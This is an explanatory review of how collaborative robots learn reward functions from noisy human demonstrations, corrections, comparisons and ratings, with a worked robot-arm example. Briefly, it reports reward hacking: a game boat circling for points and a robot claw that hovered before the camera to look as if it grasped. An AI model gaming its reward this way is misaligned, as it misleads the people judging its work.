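# Learning Reward and Preference Models from Noisy, Changing Human Feedback in Collaborative Robotics

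## What a robot learns from human feedback

A collaborative robot works in the same space as a person and usually on the same job. One example is an arm that hands parts across a workbench. People want the robot to get the job done, but they also care how close it comes to them and how long they have to wait, and they differ about which matters more. Reward learning is a group of methods for learning these preferences. The robot collects feedback from people, infers a rule that scores behaviour, and acts to score well. The feedback can be a demonstration of the task, a push on the arm, or an answer to the question of which of two movements is better. All of this feedback is imperfect because people make mistakes, change their minds, and often want several things that no single movement can deliver.

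Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a Stanford thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, defines the problem using a few terms shared across the field. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a robot goes through during a task. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as the time it saved or the distance it kept from a person. The reward function turns those measurements into a single score. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy whose trajectories earn the most reward.

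### Why engineers do not just write the reward down

Many engineers choose the weights by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses correspondence with eight research teams in that field to describe how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Setting reward weights by hand is hard, even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that should touch down between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips to learn which landings an expert preferred, then adjusted the weights to match. Five of them saw only the total reward of each clip. They made about 50 adjustments on average,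 and policies trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of runs. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. They averaged 44 adjustments, and their policies reached the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were small, so the size of this gap is uncertain. All the participants had specialist training and a ready-made list of features, which a factory worker would not have.

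A slightly wrong reward can also produce badly wrong behaviour, because a learning algorithm will exploit whatever the designer left out. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell the best-known case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's points as the reward, assuming they would track progress in the race. The boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, on fire and hitting other boats, and scored on average 20% higher than human players. The usual remedy is to edit the reward, train again and see what goes wrong next, a cycle that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes and tries to automate. The cycle takes only time in a video game, but when a robot works beside a person, every round could expose that person to a robot that is maximising the wrong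 thing.

People who can't specify the weights of a reward function can often say which of two trajectories they prefer. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to these comparisons and trains a policy to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older related method, infers the reward from behaviour, usually demonstrations. Learned rewards can also have loopholes. Dharna and colleagues also describe a robot claw trained to grasp objects using the judgments of people watching through a single camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. A robot therefore learns a reward that accounts for people's answers, which depend on what those people could see.

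### An arm, a worker and three routes

A robot arm that brings parts to a worker at a bench might have three routes: a fast route A that passes close to the worker, a careful route B that swings wide, and a middle route M. Each route has two features, time saved and clearance from the worker, both scored so that higher is better.

The features in a reward should reflect what people care about, and time alone is not enough. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people were interviewed just after comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans, and all named either safety or efficiency as their top criterion. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory, with and without help from a mobile robot. They were slower with help, yet 67% most liked the version in which the robot brought bricks and pointed out errors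 without being asked. A reward that counted only time saved would have favoured no help from the robot.

Suppose there are two kinds of worker. A careful one has weights (1, 2), so clearance counts double. A hurried one has weights (2, 1). For the careful worker, route A scores 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3 and route B scores 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Route | Time saved | Clearance | Reward for careful worker | Reward for hurried worker |
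|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| B (careful) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| M (middle) | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

### From an answer to a probability

The robot cannot see anyone's weights. It sees an answer, and needs a rule for how likely that answer would be under each set of weights. Nearly everyone in the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance of choosing an option grows with its reward advantage over the other:

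P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(B) − R(A)]))

Here R is the reward and β (beta) is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at large β they almost always pick the better option. In this example β is 2. For the careful worker, B has an advantage of 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7, so the probability of picking B is 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.7)) = 1 / 1.247 = 0.80. For the hurried worker, the advantage is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, so the probability of picking B despite its lower reward is 1 / (1 + exp(2 × 0.4)) = 1 / 3.226 = 0.31.

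Suppose the robot starts out with no idea which kind of worker it has, a probability of 0.5 for each, and the worker answers "B". Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer:

- careful: 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40
- hurried: 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.155

Dividing 0.40 by the total of 0.555 gives 0.72, the new probability that the worker is careful. A second "B" would raise it to 0.87. If the second answer were "A" instead, the probability would fall to 0.43, below its starting value, because a careful worker chooses A less often than a hurried one chooses B. Bıyık uses the same update with a continuous range of weights instead of two types. The main assumption, which Bıyık states explicitly, is that each answer depends only on the current question given the weights, and this fails when the worker is tired.

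*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a known amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit, the one that adds no further assumptions has exactly this exponential form, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. The argument extends to choices among any number of options, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same form for demonstrations. The derivation explains why the model is a sensible default, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

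The coefficient β only multiplies the reward in the formula, so weights of (1, 2) with β = 2 predict the same answers as weights of (2, 4) with β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate β from answers without a known reward to calibrate against, and that the standard model sets it to 1. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the robot in the arm example had assumed β = 10, the single "B" would have moved its belief from 0.5 to 0.98, even though the person may not have been paying attention.

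Using a single β for all questions is a simplification. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that people probably err more when two trajectories look alike or differ only in a small detail. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore lets β vary from one answer to the next. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further and gives each feature its own coefficient, which is zero if the person did not attend to that feature. In the arm example, a careful worker who does not notice clearance will judge on time alone and pick B with probability 0.27, and so will look more hurried on that question than the hurried worker.

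### Three reasons why answers conflict

Real people contradict themselves. In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues had 42 people compare 105 pairs of arm trajectories each, and repeated ten of the pairs. People gave the same answer both times 79% of the time with an ordinary interface, and 89% of the time with one that highlighted key moments and unusual feature values, so some of the inconsistency came from the display. By this measure the careful worker above is noisier than average, because someone who picks B with probability 0.80 gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time.

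Suppose a robot arm offers a person routes A and B four times, and the person chooses B, B, B, and then A. How should the robot interpret the last choice?

Perhaps the worker is careful, preferred B all along and made one mistake. Researchers call answers that differ from the person's own preference label noise. Under the model, a careful worker produces this list with probability 0.802 × 0.802 × 0.802 × 0.198, or about 0.10. Mistakes like this are easy to find. One participant in the interviews by Lyu and colleagues missed a small collision between the can and the table, and another called the whole exercise "incredibly tedious".

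The worker may instead have changed, perhaps because a deadline has come up and someone who was careful for three answers is now in a hurry. This is preference change, a real change in the reward the person would have the robot maximise. It gives the list a higher probability, 0.802 × 0.802 × 0.802 × 0.690 = 0.36, but such changes may be rare. If workers change in this way between one answer and the next only one time in twenty, the slip becomes the better explanation by about five to one. That rate has to come from evidence other than the list.

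How people want to use a robot can change within weeks. Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, followed six blind people who used a guide robot in a museum in three separate weeks. The participants began by trying out the robot's functions. Later they increasingly let it ask people to move aside in noisy or crowded places, but kept asking for themselves where it was quiet. A study of six people in one museum cannot show how common this change is. It is also unclear whether their preferences changed or they had learned what the robot was good for, but in both cases a robot relying on their first-week answers would have been wrong about what they wanted later.

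The remaining possibility is that there was no slip or change of preference. Two workers may share the bench, a careful one who gave the first three answers and a hurried one who gave the fourth. The probability is 0.36, the same as for a change of preference, because the arithmetic is identical. Or a single worker's goals may conflict. Someone with weights (1.2, 1) gets a reward of 1.28 from either route, so they are equally likely to choose either one each time, and the list has a probability of 0.06, not far below the probability for a slip.

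These explanations call for different behaviour. After a slip, the arm should stay with route B, and after a change of mind it should move to A. If two people share the bench, it needs to identify who is there. Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate some of these cases. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose what a robot should do in 1,800 pictured scenes, 20 of which were shown twice. They treated a person's disagreement with their own earlier answer as noise and disagreement between people as real difference. This division is sensible but has two limits. The researchers had picked the ten most dissimilar of 20 volunteers, so the spread among them is a poor guide to how much people ordinarily differ. Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a different answer is a slip or a change of mind.

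Feedback that conflicts with an assumed reward may reflect a different criterion rather than noise. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human answers about a simulated robot hand with the benchmark's built-in reward, which 60% of the answers in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted. The paper attributes this to exceptionally noisy labels. But purely random answers would contradict any reward only half the time on average, and the Bradley–Terry model with any β ≥ 0 gives an expected rate of at most 50%. A more natural reading is that many of these people were judging by something the benchmark's reward leaves out.

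### When the person shares the task

Much of this would also apply to someone rating videos at a desk. One difference for a worker beside the arm is that they move too. The clearance of route A is 0.2 only while the worker's hands stay where the robot expects them. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) studied 32 people painting alongside a robot and found that they preferred the versions of the robot that adapted to where they moved, and felt that it was less in their way.

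People also adapt to robots. Bıyık gives the example of self-driving cars that fail to change lanes because they do not anticipate that other drivers will slow down for them. At a workbench, this adaptation can work against the worker. Someone who has learned to lean back whenever the arm swings past no longer has near misses to complain about, and the robot may treat the silence as approval.

A robot can injure the person giving it feedback. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants corrected an arm in words, and it updated its reward after each correction. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the methods being compared made it move erratically. The precaution was clearly right, but people watching an arm on a screen have no reason to flinch, so they may want a different amount of clearance than they would near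 a real one.

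## Choosing between demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A worker can show the arm what they want by guiding it along route B by hand, pushing it aside while it follows route A, watching two routes and picking one, or pressing a button after a delivery to mark it good or bad. The arm can also learn something when the worker ignores it and carries on with the job. Each kind of feedback requires something different from the person and is prone to different errors.

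### One formula for every kind of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats all of these as choices from a set of options. Its formula extends the Bradley–Terry model to sets of any size:

P(option c) = exp(β × R(c)) / the sum of exp(β × R(c′)) over every option c′ in the set

To use it, an engineer has to decide what else the person could have done and which trajectory each option represents. Both are obvious in a comparison, because the robot has just shown the person two trajectories. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person might have shown. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen a trajectory that ends at the robot's current position over the one the robot was about to finish.

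Most of these options go unrecorded, so the engineer has to guess what they were. A wrong guess can greatly change what the robot learns, as the arm example will show.

### Demonstrations

A person gives a demonstration by guiding the robot through the task, usually by moving its arm by hand or steering it with a controller. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then looks for a reward that explains the demonstration. Early versions assumed that the demonstration was flawless and searched for reward weights under which it scored at least as well as every alternative. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that gives every trajectory a score of zero.

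The assumption that people never make mistakes also causes problems when they make small ones. In the arm example, no worker who values both time and clearance would rank the middle route M first, because either A or B scores higher whatever positive weights the worker gives the two features. If a worker demonstrated M anyway, a method that allowed no mistakes would have to infer that they cared about neither feature or disliked both.

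Maximum-entropy IRL (2008) and Bayesian IRL (2007) allow for mistakes by using the formula above with all possible trajectories as the options. Maximum-entropy IRL finds the single set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable. It subtracts the average features predicted by the current weights from the features of the demonstrated trajectory, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. Suppose the robot starts with weights (1, 1) and β = 2. The model then predicts an average time score of 0.62 and an average clearance of 0.51. Route B has 0.4 and 0.8, so a demonstration of B lowers the weight on time and raises the weight on clearance.

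The fitting stops when the predicted averages match the demonstrated ones. If the worker only demonstrates B, the averages never match, because the model always leaves some chance of A or M, so the weights grow without limit. Bayesian IRL avoids this by estimating a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, with a prior that keeps a few demonstrations from pushing the estimate to an extreme.

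With just two kinds of worker, the Bayesian calculation is short. If a worker demonstrates B when A, B and M were all possible, the likelihoods are:

- careful: exp(4.0) / [exp(2.6) + exp(4.0) + exp(3.0)] = 54.6 / 88.1 = 0.62
- hurried: exp(3.2) / [exp(4.0) + exp(3.2) + exp(3.3)] = 24.5 / 106.2 = 0.23

Starting from 0.5, the probability that the worker is careful rises to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.23) = 0.73. One comparison of B with A raised it to 0.72, so the demonstration is only slightly more informative than the comparison.

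Demonstrations are more informative when there are more ways to do the task. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that an answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information. A choice among a thousand trajectories can carry almost ten bits. If there were ten routes as fast and as close as A instead of just one, a hurried worker would have ten attractive alternatives to B, and a demonstration of B would raise the probability of "careful" to 0.86.

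A longer list of options doesn't always help, though. If the engineer had listed ten near-copies of B instead, the same demonstration would give only 0.56, because under the model even a hurried worker would quite often end up on one of the ten.

People also can't always demonstrate the motion they want. Suppose a careful worker tries to guide the arm along B, finds the wide swing awkward and ends up on M. The robot's probability for "careful" falls slightly, to 0.47, when it should have risen. If the robot had counted only A and M as options, because this person couldn't perform B, the same demonstration would have given 0.64.

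Bıyık's group describes other ways demonstrations mislead. An arm with many joints is hard to steer, and people take or avoid risks out of habit. Earlier research on driving also suggests that people want a self-driving car to be more timid than they are, so even a perfect record of how someone drives could be a bad guide to what they want from the car. Some demonstrators are still learning the task, and their early attempts reflect what they could do at the time.

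### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Comparisons require much less skill than demonstrations. Someone who cannot steer the arm around the bench can still watch two routes and say which is better. But an answer gives information only about the features on which the two routes differ. If both end at the same hand-over point, the answer doesn't show where the worker wants the part.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* includes an experiment on when to use demonstrations and when to use comparisons. A program tried to recover a reward in simulated grid worlds by requesting demonstrations, comparisons or whichever looked more useful, over ten rounds and 50 true rewards. Demonstrations ruled out many rewards in the first rounds and then stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but ended up more precise, and the program that could use both started with demonstrations and moved on to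 comparisons. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the results overstate how well both kinds of feedback work, probably more so for demonstrations.

Bıyık and colleagues also recommend collecting demonstrations before asking questions, and they give a proof. A demonstration contains the same information whenever it is given, but a robot that already has it can choose better questions. The argument holds for a single question but is less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to come close to the best series. The proof also assumes that people would give the same demonstration at any point, but someone who has watched the robot make mistakes might well give a better one.

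In their simulations, a robot given one demonstration needed 10 comparisons to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a simulated arm. Three demonstrations were not always better than one, and they slowed learning on the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce.

Bıyık's group then tested the method with 15 people and a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. The arm had to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The robot then practised in simulation with each learned reward and performed the task in a new layout. The participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and said they would rather use that system again.

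The IRL robot did surprisingly badly and often did not even try to reach the goal. For several people, it had learned to weight avoiding the block too heavily, and in one of the new layouts the block stood closer to the arm.

This result may depend on how people gave the demonstrations, so it doesn't show that comparisons are better in general. The researchers had picked the amounts of feedback so that a simulated teacher did about equally well with either system, but the real participants had to steer the arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. People who could move the arm by hand might have given much better demonstrations. The method also simplifies its formula for demonstrations by dropping the sum over alternatives. In the arm example, this would give 0.69 instead of 0.73 after a demonstration of B.

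Participants did not find comparisons easier to give, either. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so each person waited 11 minutes in total, a delay that production-line workers would not tolerate for long.

Some methods skip the step of learning a reward. They search directly for a policy that agrees with the person's comparisons or, in behaviour cloning, train a policy to copy the person's demonstrations. This works well enough if the task stays the same. But if someone moves the bench, a robot that has learned a reward can use it to plan a new route, while one that has learned only a policy may need new feedback.

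### Corrections

A worker gives a correction while the robot is working, for example by pushing the arm away when it swings close. Most earlier systems changed the arm's movement in response but learned nothing from the push, so the arm came just as close the next time. Methods that learn from corrections treat the push as evidence about the reward.

A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot has to work out which complete trajectory the push represents. A common method keeps the trajectory's start and end fixed, makes it pass through the point where the person pushed the arm, and bends the rest smoothly. The person's options are then all the pushes they could have made. A simpler method compares only two trajectories, the one the robot was following and the improved one.

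Suppose the arm is following route A and the worker pushes it onto route M. If the robot reads the push as a choice of M over A, the probability of "careful" rises to 0.64. If it takes M for the worker's ideal route, as it would with a demonstration, the probability falls to 0.47. The first reading is usually safer, because someone who pushes an arm away probably stops once it is far enough, rather than continuing until the route is perfect. Wang (2026) similarly says in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a corrected movement may be only an acceptable recovery.

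Wang also asks what a robot can learn from the moment at which people step in. The data were 876 corrections that 120 people had made while supervising an arm as it picked up and placed objects. Wang turned each one into a set of comparisons using two rules:

- *How people corrected.* The program lined up the corrected movement with the one the robot had planned, at 30 matching points, and assumed that the corrected one was better at every point.
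- *When they corrected.* The program assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, so that each moment before the push was worse than the one before it.

A neural network learned to score the robot's behaviour from these comparisons. Wang then used the scores on corrections left out of its training to infer the person's goal for the task and to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. In the runs Wang used to choose the settings, the "how" rule was better at inferring the goal, with an error of 0.07 against 0.16 on a scale where zero is a perfect match. The "when" rule was better at predicting the intervention, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18.

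A model that used both rules did well on both tests, including for people whose corrections it had never seen. Wang concludes that the two sources complement each other, but the support for this is weak because the combined model was not significantly better than the "when" rule alone on either test. The learned scores were also never used to control a robot, so nobody knows yet whether they would reduce how often people have to step in.

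The timing of corrections may be harder to interpret at a workbench. People in this dataset were there to supervise the arm, but a worker whose hands are full will push late or not at all. The robot could then attribute the correction to the wrong part of the route. Corrections do have the advantage of continuing during normal work, so a Kalman filter, which revises a running estimate after each new measurement, can use them to track a worker's changing preferences.

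### Ratings and the stop button

Pressing "good" or "bad" takes the worker almost no effort. Experiments have found that people rate a robot against what they expected from it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* therefore treats "bad" as a choice of the expected trajectory over the one the robot took, rather than as a score.

This makes the rating depend on what the worker expected, which the robot can't observe. Suppose the arm takes route M and the worker presses "bad". The probability of "careful" rises to 0.61 if the worker had expected B, but falls to 0.38 if they had expected A. Expectations probably also rise as the robot improves, so a worker whose preferences haven't changed could rate the same route "good" on Monday and "bad" on Friday.

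When a worker presses the stop button, the robot can also infer that standing still was better than whatever it was about to do. This is valuable evidence after a near miss, but a press provides no useful evidence about the robot's behavior if the worker was just leaving for lunch.

The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. If a worker hits the stop button instead of nudging the arm, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* shows how to model this by applying the same formula twice, first to the kind of feedback and then to the feedback itself. In practice, people may use whichever button is closest, in which case their choice reveals little about their preferences.

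### Putting different kinds together

Because one formula covers every kind of feedback, a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods. In the arm example, a demonstration of B, a comparison in favour of B and a push from A to M together raise the probability of "careful" to 0.93. Each kind can have its own β, so the robot can give less weight to a clumsy demonstration than to a comparison. Multiplying again assumes that the answers are independent, but a worker who misjudges how close the arm comes will make the same error in all three, which will make the robot too confident.

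A small case study in the same paper shows why combining feedback types can help. An engineer set weights by hand for an arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The weights worked in the two layouts the engineer tried, but many other weights would have produced the same movements there, and some of them brought the arm too close to the person or the table in new layouts. One improved trajectory and one comparison were enough to rule out those weights, although the study treated every answer as error-free.

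A real robot arm has too many possible trajectories for a program to sum over them all. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) avoids the sum by turning all feedback into comparisons. Its program makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and trains a neural network to score the original above the copies. It also trains the network to score each correction above both the movement it replaced and distorted copies of the correction. The program uses ordinary comparisons unchanged.

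This has two side effects. By choosing the number of copies, the engineer decides how much a demonstration counts relative to a comparison. Ranking a correction above its own copies also assumes that the person pushed the arm to the best position nearby, and most people mean less than that when they push it.

Mehta and Losey first tried the method on 15 simulated teachers, who each gave six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons worked better than six pieces of any one kind, or three each of any two kinds. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the teacher gave all the demonstrations in advance but could see what the robot had learned before making the next correction.

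Fifteen people then taught a real arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four methods and gave six pieces of feedback with each. The mixed method came closest to the intended movement on average in all three tasks. It was significantly better than behaviour cloning only in the distance task, and people did not significantly prefer it to behaviour cloning or find it easier to use. The methods differed in their learning algorithms as well as their feedback, so the study can't separate the benefit of mixing feedback from that of a better algorithm.

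In this study, people using two of the other methods could correct part of the movement instead of demonstrating all of it again. They kept demonstrating the full movement because, after two demonstrations, the robot was still too far off for its movement to be worth correcting.

In a separate test with simulated teachers, methods that had a complete list of the relevant features did as well as the neural network or better. When the list was missing features, the network usually did better. If an arm's engineers are confident that time and clearance cover what people care about, the simple weighted sum is probably the better choice.

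### When the person and the robot act together

In IRL, the person performs the task as if no robot were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the task as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows its weights. They see each other's actions, and both try to collect as much reward as possible over the whole game. Teaching and learning happen without being written into the rules, because a robot that knows the weights will earn more reward later.

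Ordinary IRL is a special case of this game, in which the person acts as an expert working alone and the robot responds as well as it can to what it observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not the best strategy in general, and illustrate why with an example about office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49, an expert working alone would make two paperclips and the robot would make 90 more, for a total reward of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the first two items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that interprets this as a signal makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

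A worker might similarly swing the arm in a very wide arc to show that clearance matters. A robot using ordinary IRL would take the exaggeration literally and stay too far away.

The game is hard to solve. Although the robot only needs to remember its current beliefs about the weights, the original method has to consider what the person would do under every possible set of weights. With three possible actions and ten kinds of worker, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that avoids this growth and no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. In the solutions to the paper's larger problems, the model person does teach, and the robot does better because it treats the person's actions as teaching.

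Real people may not teach well, because they would have to think about how the robot learns while also doing the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that they could find it easier to just do the task well, which seems right for someone with a job to finish.

People who don't teach still make choices as they work. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 21 people make pizzas with an arm that passed them the ingredients. Beforehand, each person picked a preference about the order of the ingredients or how many could be on the shared workspace at once. Whenever they added or returned an ingredient, the program treated that action as a choice over everything else they could have done at that moment. They could also press buttons to mark the arm's actions as acceptable or unacceptable.

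In simulation, combining the person's actions with their button presses gave more accurate weight estimates than using either alone. After ten pizzas, the error was 0.15 with both sources, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. But the simulated people pressed a button at every step and never pressed the wrong one.

With real people and three pizzas, the errors were 0.85, 0.91 and 1.01, and the overall difference between the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also calculated that an arm using the learned weights would have acted against the person's preference 36% of the time with both sources, 33% with the person's actions alone and 47% with the buttons alone, so adding the buttons gave no visible benefit. They did all of this afterwards from recorded data, and the arm did not adapt during the study. Still, the person's own actions were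 at least as useful as the buttons and took no extra effort.

The method only works if the same weights explain how people act and how they want the robot to act. That assumption is reasonable for the order of pizza toppings, but less so for speed and clearance. A worker who moves quickly and reaches across the bench may still want the arm to keep its distance, just as drivers may want a self-driving car to be more cautious than they are.

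van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024), in *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, keep the two apart. In their system, a person and an arm carry an object together, and the robot has one reward for the person and another for itself. After each attempt it updates the person's reward with maximum-entropy IRL, predicts how the person will respond next time and plans its own actions around that. The system also separates where the person wants the object to go from how they like to get there. The same distinction matters for corrections at the bench, since a worker who pushes the arm to the left might want more clearance or might just want the part somewhere else.

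If the worker can easily move the arm at the bench, one demonstration is a sensible start. A few comparisons can then settle the trade-off between time and clearance before the arm works close to anyone, and the worker can make corrections once its motion is nearly right. None of the experiments above tested this whole sequence with people doing a real job.

| Feedback | What it costs the person | What it reveals | When to choose it |
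|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Effort, and enough skill to move the arm | The whole movement, including where it should end | At the start, if people can perform what they want |
| Comparison | Time to watch two movements and wait for the next pair | How the person trades off the features that differ | After a demonstration, or when people can't move the arm well |
| Correction | A push at the right moment, close to a moving arm | Which part of the movement is wrong, and roughly when it became unacceptable | Once the robot is nearly right |
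| Good/bad rating | One press of a button | Whether the movement met the person's expectations | As an extra, when people have little time |
| The person's own actions | Nothing extra | Preferences that apply to their own work as well as the robot's | Throughout the job, if people want the robot to work the way they do |

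## Choosing which questions to ask

With three routes, the arm can ask the worker about only three pairs, but a real arm has far more to choose from. In one set of experiments, Bıyık and colleagues' program picked each question from 500,000 random pairs. Few workers would answer more than a few dozen questions, so the robot looks for those whose answers should teach it the most, an approach called active querying.

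### Expected information gain

The usual measure of a question's usefulness is expected information gain, the average amount, in bits, by which its answer reduces the robot's uncertainty. A robot that assigns equal probability to "careful" and "hurried" has one bit of uncertainty, so a question whose answer is certain to reveal which is correct has an expected information gain of one bit.

If someone picks the first option with probability p, the uncertainty about their answer is

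H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty about an answer, measured in bits, is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

With β = 2, a careful worker picks B over A with probability 0.802 and a hurried one with probability 0.310, for an average of 0.556. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is H(0.556) = 0.991 bits. The uncertainty in each worker's answer is 0.718 bits for the careful worker and 0.893 bits for the hurried one, for an average of 0.805 bits. The question's expected information gain is therefore 0.991 − 0.805 = 0.186 bits.

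| Question | Careful worker picks the first | Hurried worker picks the first | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.186 | 0.494 |
| M or A | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.052 | 0.498 |
| B or M | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.050 | 0.479 |
| A or an identical copy of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |

The last column shows an older rule, volume removal, which favours questions whose answers look equally likely to the robot. For two options its score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the average probability of the first answer. The score doesn't account for how hard the question is for the person, so M or A ranks above B or A, and two copies of the same route rank highest, even though the worker can only guess between them. Bıyık and colleagues prove that any pair of identical options gets the highest possible score. They also describe a car whose only information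 is that its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting that range in half could lead it to ask whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better.

They compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the movements learned from those questions. The same researchers' test against Bayesian IRL used volume removal to choose questions, so it may have understated how well learning from comparisons can work.

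### "About equal" and "skip"

People often know when they can't decide. *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani et al., 2016) describes a method that lets people say so and uses those answers to choose later questions. A user study suggested that the method needed fewer questions than methods that forced a choice and was nearly as accurate.

Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer to the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people can't reliably notice small differences in reward. With their setting for the smallest noticeable difference, the probability that a careful worker picks A over B falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the question's information gain rises from 0.186 to 0.21 bits. An "about equal" answer is also evidence about the weights. It lowers the probability that the worker is careful from 0.5 to 0.44, because the two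 routes are closer in reward for a hurried worker.

It is safer to offer separate "skip" and "about equal" buttons and to learn nothing about the weights from a skip. The worker may have skipped because their hands were full or the video was unclear, and a robot that took this for "about equal" would change its belief for no reason.

### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes up the worker's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 bits per question and the worker keeps choosing B over A. The first three questions provide 0.186, 0.153 and 0.089 bits, but the fourth would provide only 0.042, so the arm stops after three answers, 95% sure that the worker is careful.

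This rule depends on how many bits ten seconds of a worker's time is worth, which nobody knows. Bıyık and colleagues had to tune this value on simulated users. The rule also assumes that preferences stay the same. If a new deadline would have led the worker to answer "A" to the fourth question, the arm would have to detect the change some other way, such as from how the worker responds to its movements.

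Information is also useful only if it can change what the robot does. Before the arm asks any questions, route B has the highest average reward, 1.8 against 1.65 for A. If the worker says they prefer A to B, the arm should switch to A. Asking the worker to compare A and B gains about 0.07 in reward per delivery, averaged over both possible answers. Asking them to compare M and A gains nothing by itself, because B remains the best choice after either answer.

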